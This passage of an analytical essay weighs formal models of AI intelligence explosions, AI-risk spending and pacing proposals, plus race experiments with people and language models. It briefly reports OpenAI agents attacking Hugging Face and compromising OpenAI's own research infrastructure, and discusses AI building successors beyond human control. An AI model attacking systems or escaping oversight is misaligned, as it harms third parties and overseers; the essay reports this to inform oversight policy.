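4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. To keep the sum simple, the authors round up to nine doublings, which take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17.

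| Doublings completed | Length of the latest one | Time since the start | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14.1 months | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 months | 16.1 months | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 months | 17.3 months | 11.4 times |

In the model, the growth rate reaches ten times today's only at the end of the 17 months, when a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. By then A has risen about 370-fold, which would take a little over three years at today's pace.

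The length of the first doubling only scales the timetable. If it were nine months, the tenfold point would come after 34 months. The difference between λ and β has a much larger effect. If that difference were 0.05, r would still be above 1, but reaching the tenfold point would take about ten years and 66 doublings. A value of r just above 1 therefore produces acceleration, but not enough to fit years of progress into months.

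The estimate of λ is surprisingly high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, so researchers must help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. Ord gives the standard assumption that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, p would be 0.99 and progress would slow very slightly. If λ were 1 but r kept its estimated value of about 1.39, β would fall to 0.72 and the tenfold point would move from 17 months to about 23. Using the timetable therefore requires good estimates of both λ and β, not just their ratio.

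Chan and colleagues also assume that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to gains in training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". More efficient software for running AI clearly allows more AI researchers on the same computers. But the 4.5 months and the estimates of λ and β concern the efficiency of training, which leads to more capable systems rather than more of them.

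### Why nobody expects the infinity

With these numbers, A becomes infinite after 19 months. In an equation of this form, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. Growth is therefore twice its initial rate when half the time has gone, ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent. The tenfold increase comes only two months before the singularity.

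Chan and colleagues say that the infinite result at the end of the curve is impossible because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Their definition of an intelligence explosion requires only that years of progress happen in months or less, so the argument doesn't depend on growth becoming infinite.

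Ord is not sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He compares these models to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well until some limit flattens the curve. An explosive curve that fits for only a short time could still be a useful model if it covers a huge range of capabilities. Solomonoff similarly wrote in 1985 that infinities in science usually show where equations stop being valid. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper.

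It makes sense to give the model less weight further along its curve, where something outside the model is more likely to have stopped the acceleration. Doubling the growth rate takes about a sixfold rise in A, a tenfold increase takes a 370-fold rise, and a hundredfold increase takes about a 130,000-fold rise.

Training time could constrain growth early on. Large training runs can now take three months or more, but in the model, A doubles in less time than that from the third doubling onwards, and the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Developers could get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go. Ord's alternative equations explicitly include such delays.

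The warning about extrapolation applies here too. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year. In this calculation, A rises more than sixfold a year at the start, and its growth then accelerates.

### What the calculation supports

The paper's argument has four steps: AI is taking over AI research, this will add an enormous number of researchers, their work could speed up progress despite obstacles, and progress that fast would be dangerous. Only the third step uses the growth equation.

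The first step is based on company data and trends. Anthropic, for instance, reported that AI did 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

The second step estimates how much research AI could do with OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work each day, though Chan and colleagues allow for the estimate being ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. Even the lowest figure, 2 million, is far above the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

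The third step faces several obstacles, and the calculation covers only one, the difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues say their finding on this "relies on limited data and stylized modeling assumptions". In two of the three subfields, the plausible range for r includes values below 1. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and the authors describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. They cite a separate theoretical model to argue that tasks AI can't easily do need not prevent an explosion, but admit they lack data on which tasks those will be.

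The calculation therefore gives some support to the claim that an explosion is possible, which is all the paper's main argument needs, but much less to any particular date. It also assumes full automation, which has not happened. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9 per cent, though they think it has been rising.

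The paper's main text mentions the five-week figure in a single sentence, which says it applies if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck emerges. The press gave the figure much more prominence. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported near the top of the article that a year's advances could occur in "a matter of weeks", and further down that the paper's authors consider an explosion far from certain. Dong (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, put the five-week figure in the headline.

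### Which policy requests need the model

Chan and colleagues make three groups of requests, the first about visibility. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measures of how far they have automated AI research and how fast AI is improving. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would help outsiders estimate r. Independent evaluators might test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company.

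The second group of measures would let governments steer or slow an explosion. Governments could set conditions for continued development, including limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also require some automated research to run in isolated environments, fund safety work, and develop ways to pause particular research workloads and to check compliance with international agreements.

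The third group is about adapting. It includes emergency plans, faster government decisions, legal limits on how governments use AI, and defences against biological attacks.

We can see which requests depend on the model by imagining that r turned out to be 0.8. AI would still take over much of AI research, but progress would fade instead of accelerating.

| Request | Reason that doesn't need the model | Case for it if r were 0.8 |
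|---|---|---|
| Reports on research automation | Outsiders can't see what companies do internally | Still strong |
| Incident reports and isolated environments | OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face | Still strong |
| Biological defences and limits on government use of AI | Current progress already creates these risks, and safeguards take years | Strong, but less urgent |
| Ways to pause research workloads | Automated research may be hard to oversee at any speed | Moderate |
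| Limits on how fast capabilities may rise | Ordinary progress may also outpace safety work | Much weaker |

The reporting requests depend least on the model, and doubts about the model strengthen them, because the reports would supply the missing data. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson had already recommended monitoring for early signs of an explosion and putting technical safeguards in place before automating AI research. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

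Limits on the rise in capabilities depend most on the model, but it doesn't show where a government should set them. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how A should combine gains in efficiency with gains in capability, so a rule that allowed A to double once a year would have no clear meaning. The equation also leaves out the downsides of intervening. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours, and that slower progress would delay benefits such as new medicines.

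The model contributes to the policy argument mainly by estimating how long governments would have to act. Chan and colleagues say governments must prepare in advance because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. In their calculation, progress is twice as fast as today after nine and a half months, and ten times as fast less than eight months later. A government that started drafting rules only after the first doubling in speed would have less than eight months to finish them before progress reached the tenfold mark. If λ − β were 0.05, it would have more than four years.

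## The view that models should help set budgets and policy

People who want models to help set budgets and policy start from the fact that even a government with no view about AI risk has a budget for reducing it, though that budget may be zero. Any budget makes sense only given certain beliefs about how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove. If officials write those beliefs down as equations and inputs, other people can vary one at a time and see how the result changes.

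Supporters of this view also distrust intuition about anything that compounds. The essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* considers whether funders should hurry if advanced AI is close. The answer depends on exponentially growing investments, a future that may never arrive and a complicated link between research spending and results. Few people can combine these in their heads. The author concedes that the model isn't correct, and claims only that the intuition in favour of hurrying doesn't come from a basic mathematical error.

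The last argument for using models is that they can help decide how large a measure should be. Most people would agree that slowing AI gives safety researchers more time, but that is true whether the delay lasts a day or a decade. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to compare measures of different sizes, and in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that it should guide policy on catastrophes too. They think democratic governments can't use the usual alternative, an appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

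### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies cost-benefit analysis to AI existential risk as a whole. Charles Jones, whose growth equation appears in the models of automated research, at first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics. But Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. This suggested to him that economists could treat AI as another mortality risk and ask what avoiding it is worth.

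US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes some time in the next 10 to 20 years, this would justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income every year, provided the spending worked.

The model adds the question of whether it works. One person stands for the whole country and divides an income y between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. This goes on for T years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The person chooses x to maximise

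u(c) + (1 − δ(x))V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the discounted value of the life that remains after the danger has passed, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction. Jones assumes that spending reduces this probability as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending the risk is δ₀. Money can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly. Jones sets α by way of a more intuitive number, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar does as much good in either use:

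e^(αx) = αφδ₀V/u′(c)

where u′(c) is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. With Jones's baseline inputs and no spending, the right side is about 4.2 and the left side is 1, so the first dollar spent on safety does 4.2 times as much good as a dollar of consumption. The two sides meet when x reaches 15.8 per cent of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how the best share moves when one input changes.

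| Input | Baseline | Lower value | Best share | Higher value | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Removable fraction (φ) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.8 | 20.8% |
| Removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m | 8.3% | $15m | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger (T) | 10 | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

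These figures exclude the value of future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

The effectiveness of spending, φ and ξ together, matters most. The value of life comes from government practice and the risk is at least supported by surveys, but Jones sets both effectiveness numbers at 0.5, roughly the middle of the possible range. The best share falls to zero if φ is below about 0.12 or ξ is below about 0.15. Very effective spending also lowers the share, because less money is then needed. If spending 1 per cent of GDP for a single year removed half of the removable risk, the best share would be about 0.9 per cent. Jones's range for ξ stops at 0.99, which excludes solutions that cheap.

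To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. A government has to choose one share before it knows which run is closest to reality, so the zeros don't by themselves justify spending nothing. With the same ranges, the best single choice is between 10 and 11 per cent, because underspending does great harm in the runs where spending works well, and this outweighs the money wasted in the others.

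Advocates have used the result with less care. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), whose title means a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, gives Jones's conclusion as 1 to 8 per cent of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. The post doesn't explain that the two percentages are an average and a threshold from a set of runs, a third of which came out at zero. The dollar figures are also inconsistent with the percentages, because if 1 per cent of GDP is $290 billion, 8 per cent is $2.3 trillion. According to an article in Quality Digest, Jones himself argues that even a 1 per cent probability of disaster justifies economically large action, but that the many unknowns rule out an exact figure.

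A second model seems to support Jones, but it can't help with the effectiveness numbers, where his model is weakest. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner who accepted some of the lowest risk estimates among AI experts would still give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment removes all the danger, so their figure measures only what complete safety would be worth.

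Covid-19 also provides a check on the method. In 2020 Jones and two colleagues used a similar model, with an early mortality estimate of 0.44 per cent, and found that society would pay 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths. The actual loss of activity was about 4 per cent of GDP, a seventh of that. Jones sees little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount, so people may have spent too little. Multiplying a small probability by $10 million may also overstate what people will give up.

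Despite these doubts, the model is useful for working out what a low budget implies. With the other inputs at baseline, spending nothing makes sense only if the risk over the coming decade is below about 0.24 per cent, or if φ or ξ is below the thresholds above. An official who rejects the 15.8 per cent can be asked which input is wrong, and that discussion is worthwhile even if nobody believes the figure. The model is much less useful for deciding how to divide the budget, because x is a single kind of spending that could be technical research, inspections or biological defences. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, but doesn't answer the question.

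### When to spend it

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) ask how fast donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, should spend the money they had set aside for AI risk. They take the total as given, and estimated that these donors were spending at most 3 per cent of it a year. In their model, money left invested grows, but it is worth nothing if AGI arrives before it is spent.

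A single funder divides spending between research (x) and influence over AI developers (z), and three quantities change over time. With the inputs that Cook guessed, they are

Money: dM/dt = gM − x − z

Research: dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

Influence: dI/dt = k(t)z^0.2 I^0.3 − 0.25I

Unspent money grows at a rate g, which starts at 20 per cent a year and falls towards 8.5 per cent. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns, so doubling research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Research goes out of date slowly, while influence has a half-life of less than three years. The term k(t) represents how influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, but having some influence makes it easier to gain more.

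Research and influence combine into one number, preparedness (S), in which each can partly replace the other. The probability that AGI goes well if it arrives in a given year is then

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−m(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. The parameters m and S₀ set the steepness and position of the middle part. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises Q averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI, with a discount of 2 per cent a year for other disasters that could make the work useless. A computer has to search for the solution, and it doesn't always find the best one.

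Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI to find roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

The date of AGI matters most. In the hard case, moving it from 2030 to 2040 cuts the spending rate from 35 to 8 per cent. The effect of difficulty is less obvious and would be hard to work out without a calculation. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, but slower spending if it is further off. The S-shaped curve helps explain this. A funder that can't yet afford to reach the steep part may do better to save until it can, but only if there is time.

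The recommended spending rates are much less certain. The full model has around 40 inputs that users can set, more than the AI Futures Model has, though users can switch most features off. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, "sometimes no more". When he later replaced his single guesses with ranges for nearly all of them, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, near the bottom of the original results. If the funder could change the rate once, the best plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. In the earlier model from the essay on urgency, the best rate never exceeds 5 per cent, even with an early date for AGI. All these calculations support spending faster than 3 per cent a year, but a funder couldn't use them to choose between 5 and 30 per cent.

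Cook and Corlouer estimated the movement's total wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, weeks after they published. They had estimated annual growth of 20 per cent by comparing the $32.3 billion with $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's share, growth over the same period was only about 6 per cent a year. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, although even at 5 per cent growth that rate stayed above the rate at which donors were spending. Anyone who had used the published rates could see which number to change and run the model again, which is the kind of checking supporters of explicit models have in mind.

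In the comments under *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader thought the 2 per cent discount was far too high for disasters unrelated to AI. In a second model in the article, the heaviest spending begins only after the year when AGI is most likely to arrive, and the same reader asked whether this was a "reductio against the model". The article is also inconsistent about how much the best schedule improves on spending a constant 4 per cent. For medium difficulty and AGI by 2040, the improvement is 14.9 per cent in the table but around 30 per cent in the discussion.

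Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is how it treats outside research. Universities and AI companies also work on safety, and if they do a great deal of it, the donors' schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't postpone AGI, so it can't represent a campaign to slow AI down.

### What Amodei's proposals would delay

In a November 2026 essay on slowing AI down, Dario Amodei proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on AI that improves its own successors. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

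Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed its next pretraining run, the long first stage of training a new model, by six weeks.

Two groups estimated the effects of these measures within days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project published its own estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimated the effect of a different measure, a 15 per cent cap on the share of a company's computing power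 that goes into making AI more capable.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
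| 60–90-day wait | AI research fully automated | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power | Intelligence explosion | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock explain that during a waiting period, the company continues its research with its best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose the new model would make research 25 per cent faster. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 48 days with the new model, so it loses 12 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. These losses add up over successive models, and they grow as the jumps in research speed get bigger. This is why 60-day waits can together delay superintelligence by more than 60 days, and why the estimated delays are longer for later milestones.

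The training delay is different because it happens once and affects one run. Anthropic's researchers keep working with their existing models during the six weeks, so the company loses little of the research that drives progress in the takeoff model. Per day of waiting, the 60-day rule delays superintelligence by 2.1 days, while the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 0.06 days. Lifland suspects the 0.06 figure is slightly too low. The two figures also measure delays to different milestones, so their ratio is only rough.

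### What the delay figures add

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock's main conclusion is that the waiting periods wouldn't do this, which is clear even without the takeoff model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins improving itself, and calls the 14-day wait inadequate. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days and six 60-day waits to 360, still less than a year. These totals exaggerate the delay because they assume that research stops completely during each wait.

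The calculation is more useful when someone has to choose between measures. The estimates strongly suggest that a two-week rule about internal use would matter more than six weeks without a major training run, though a person might reasonably guess the opposite. They also help in deciding how long a waiting period should be. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because each day of waiting achieves less in the 60-day case than in the 14-day case. A legislator can use this kind of result even if the 126-day estimate is off by a factor of two.

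The figures depend on how much faster each new model makes research, which is disputed. METR estimated that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing power that a company would buy to make use of faster researchers. If so, a waiting period would achieve less than if METR's figure were right, and limits on computing power look better. In Tadepalli's illustrative equation, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for research on capabilities. By this equation, cutting that share to 15 per cent, with the same labour, would reduce progress to 52 per cent of its previous rate.

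The choice between waiting periods and compute caps is closer than the table suggests. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, but says this judgement may well change. Caps slow research immediately, while waiting periods have more lasting benefits, so combining them would be ideal.

The estimates also depend on the exact terms of the rule. Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, while Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier of capabilities. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it lasts throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic describes its commitment as an experiment. Lifland also stresses that the figures for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions.

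The takeoff model's dates are uncertain, and its December 2025 version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous version did. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the model originally based this date on METR's time horizons, although nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would be less willing to lose for coding than its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An error in the date matters less for an estimate of delay, because the modeller compares two runs of the same model, with and without the wait, and the error affects both. An error in how strongly AI speeds up research doesn't cancel in this way.

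### Reasons other than delay

Amodei had other reasons for these measures. The six weeks are meant for improving security and alignment, so their value depends on what Anthropic's staff get done, which the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes safety work in its model. In one scenario, a developer pauses and moves its research computing power to safety, and safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. At that rate, a six-week pause would produce about 13 weeks' worth of safety knowledge. Anthropic hasn't promised to move its computing power this way, but the example shows how a delay of a few days could come with a much larger gain in safety.

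The 14-day wait is partly a demonstration. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that the company believes in the principles it wants in law, and hopes to formalise them over time. Lifland, who wants a longer wait, agrees that a short one is useful practice. Whether other companies or legislators copy it could matter far more than the 37 days, but the delay calculations don't estimate whether they will.

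Amodei also wants the speed limit to prevent AI models from building their successors, and those successors from building theirs, without human intervention or understanding. He calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. An arrival date doesn't measure whether people keep this control, so a modeller would also need to report how fast progress becomes at its peak and how much of the work people can still follow. A limit that delays superintelligence by only four months could still slow the final stretch, which might help the people overseeing it a good deal.

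Even the value of the delay depends on judgements from outside the takeoff model. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he opposes a complete pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people, not the value of creating future ones, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. For many inputs, the best strategy in his timing models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. All of them could accept the estimate of 126 days and still disagree about whether to require the wait.

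## The view that models should only generate hypotheses

The 126-day delay and Jones's 15.8 per cent of GDP both depend on inputs that nobody has measured well. Some economists and philosophers of science think researchers shouldn't use toy models to produce such figures. In their view, a model can show that a mechanism could operate and help researchers decide what to measure. They would give it no weight in estimating the size of an effect or allocating resources until somebody has tested the mechanism in conditions similar to those where it would be applied.

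The philosopher Anna Alexandrova defended a version of this view in 2008, using the US government's auctions of radio spectrum in the 1990s as her example. Game theorists had models only of much simpler auctions. The government wanted companies to bid for many licences at once, and the value of one licence depended on which others a company won. Alexandrova argued that the models supplied incomplete causal claims, for example that open bidding raises prices under some unspecified conditions. Experimenters then ran laboratory auctions to test which claims held under the rules the government was considering. The economist Ariel Rubinstein is more sceptical. He compares economic models to fables, which can sharpen a reader's thinking without giving practical advice.

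The toy models of AI also contain incomplete claims. One is that competition makes developers less careful under some conditions. Another is that automated research speeds itself up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Researchers have started to collect evidence on both.

### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people up online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The average race lasted nine rounds.

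The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. But winners and tied players, unlike losers, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For players who never change their choice, these rules imply the following average earnings.

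| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe almost exactly as often at 90 per cent as at 60, although a pair that always chose it could expect only a quarter as much money at 90 per cent. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group to test a model's prediction that the differences would be larger at low risk. Unsafe play was more common in that group, but from the second round on,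 the differences between groups were not statistically significant after controlling for what had already happened in the race.

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. The result agrees in direction with the 2013 race model, in which a team's best reply to a less careful rival is to cut its own safety too.

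The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect is only just significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out how people played in the first round (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

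On the hypothesis-only view, these patterns are new hypotheses, and the next step is another experiment with the predictions registered in advance. Fernández Domingos and Han say that the patterns don't establish cause, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. They also built a small evolutionary model in which players copy successful strategies, and it reproduces the main differences between the groups. But they chose its four strategies after seeing how people had played, so the fit is a weak test of the model.

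A larger gap is that the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful, which is the claim that matters most for policy. Every participant had a rival, and the rules of competition were the same in all three groups. The paper still recommends reducing competitive pressure. Experimenters could test whether competition makes people less careful by giving some players the same choices and risks but no rival.

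### Language models in the same race

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, extended to as many as five players. A model can return a correctly formatted choice without understanding the game, so they first tested each model with 41 short questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of the race. Models sometimes recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race and estimating what a choice was worth. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels on the two choices, could change how it played later, even though the game was the same.

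The seven models they tested did not share a strategy. Two models could choose Unsafe about equally often and still react differently to the level of risk, the rival's last move and their position in the race. Unsafe play also didn't rise steadily with the number of players, as one would expect from most versions of the 2013 model. This isn't a clean test of that expectation, because adding players also changes how many points each choice earns. Two companies that both choose Safe earn 1 point each per round, while five that all choose Safe lose 0.2 points each.

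### From the laboratory to AI companies

Neither experiment is strong evidence about AI companies. The human players came from an online panel, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, and played about nine rounds. An AI company has a board, regulators and a reputation, and it can talk to its rivals. In the game, an unsafe player risks only their own earnings, whereas the main worry about an AI race is harm to everybody else.

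The game also gives no warnings, because a setback can come only at the end, so a player can't have a near miss and slow down. OpenAI did have a warning in July 2026, when it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it put extra security restrictions on one model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. A company in a race can evidently stop for safety reasons and keep most of its chips busy while it does so, but the game can't represent either.

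How the language models played would matter more directly if companies let AI agents decide how much risk to take, but OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tried.

The laboratory experiment therefore gives somewhat more support to the direction of the effect in the race hypothesis, because people do seem to act more recklessly when others do. But we still can't estimate the size of the effect among companies, since we can't use the 1.8 from this game to predict how far one company would cut its safety testing after another did.

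### Estimating r from past research

In the growth models, r is the number to measure. The values in the 17-month calculation come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill 2025, for Epoch AI). Ho and Whitfill use the growth model's rule that, when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

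Ho and Whitfill measured efficiency by the reduction in computing power needed to train a system to the same performance. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year in three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. Chan and colleagues give the 90 per cent intervals, which have a 90 per cent chance of containing r if the model and its starting assumptions are right. Only one of the three, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above the threshold of 1. The others are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

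The intervals don't cover errors in the data, and there are several:

- A count of language-model papers misses ideas from elsewhere. Many language models use residual connections, for instance, which owe a lot to work in computer vision.
- For efficiency, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, not a yearly series, so they had to assume that progress was constant.
- Computing power grew quickly over the same period. Some software improvements help far more in large training runs than in small ones, so the data may credit software with gains that came partly from extra chips. This would make the estimates of r too high.
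- Most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make them too low.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't use papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field rose about threefold. As continuous growth rates these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Judging by how the company divided its research budget, they gave computing power a weight of about 0.67 and staff the remaining 0.33. Their formula then gives

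r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is just below the threshold. If efficiency had risen 3.2-fold a year instead of threefold, r would have come out just above 1. Nobody can measure the efficiency of AI software that precisely. This method also ignores researchers outside the company, whose ideas OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill think their numbers, and academic computing power, have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would then lower the growth of research effort and raise r.

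### The problem of computing power

All these estimates come from years in which the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. How much this difference matters depends on whether more researchers can substitute for more chips.

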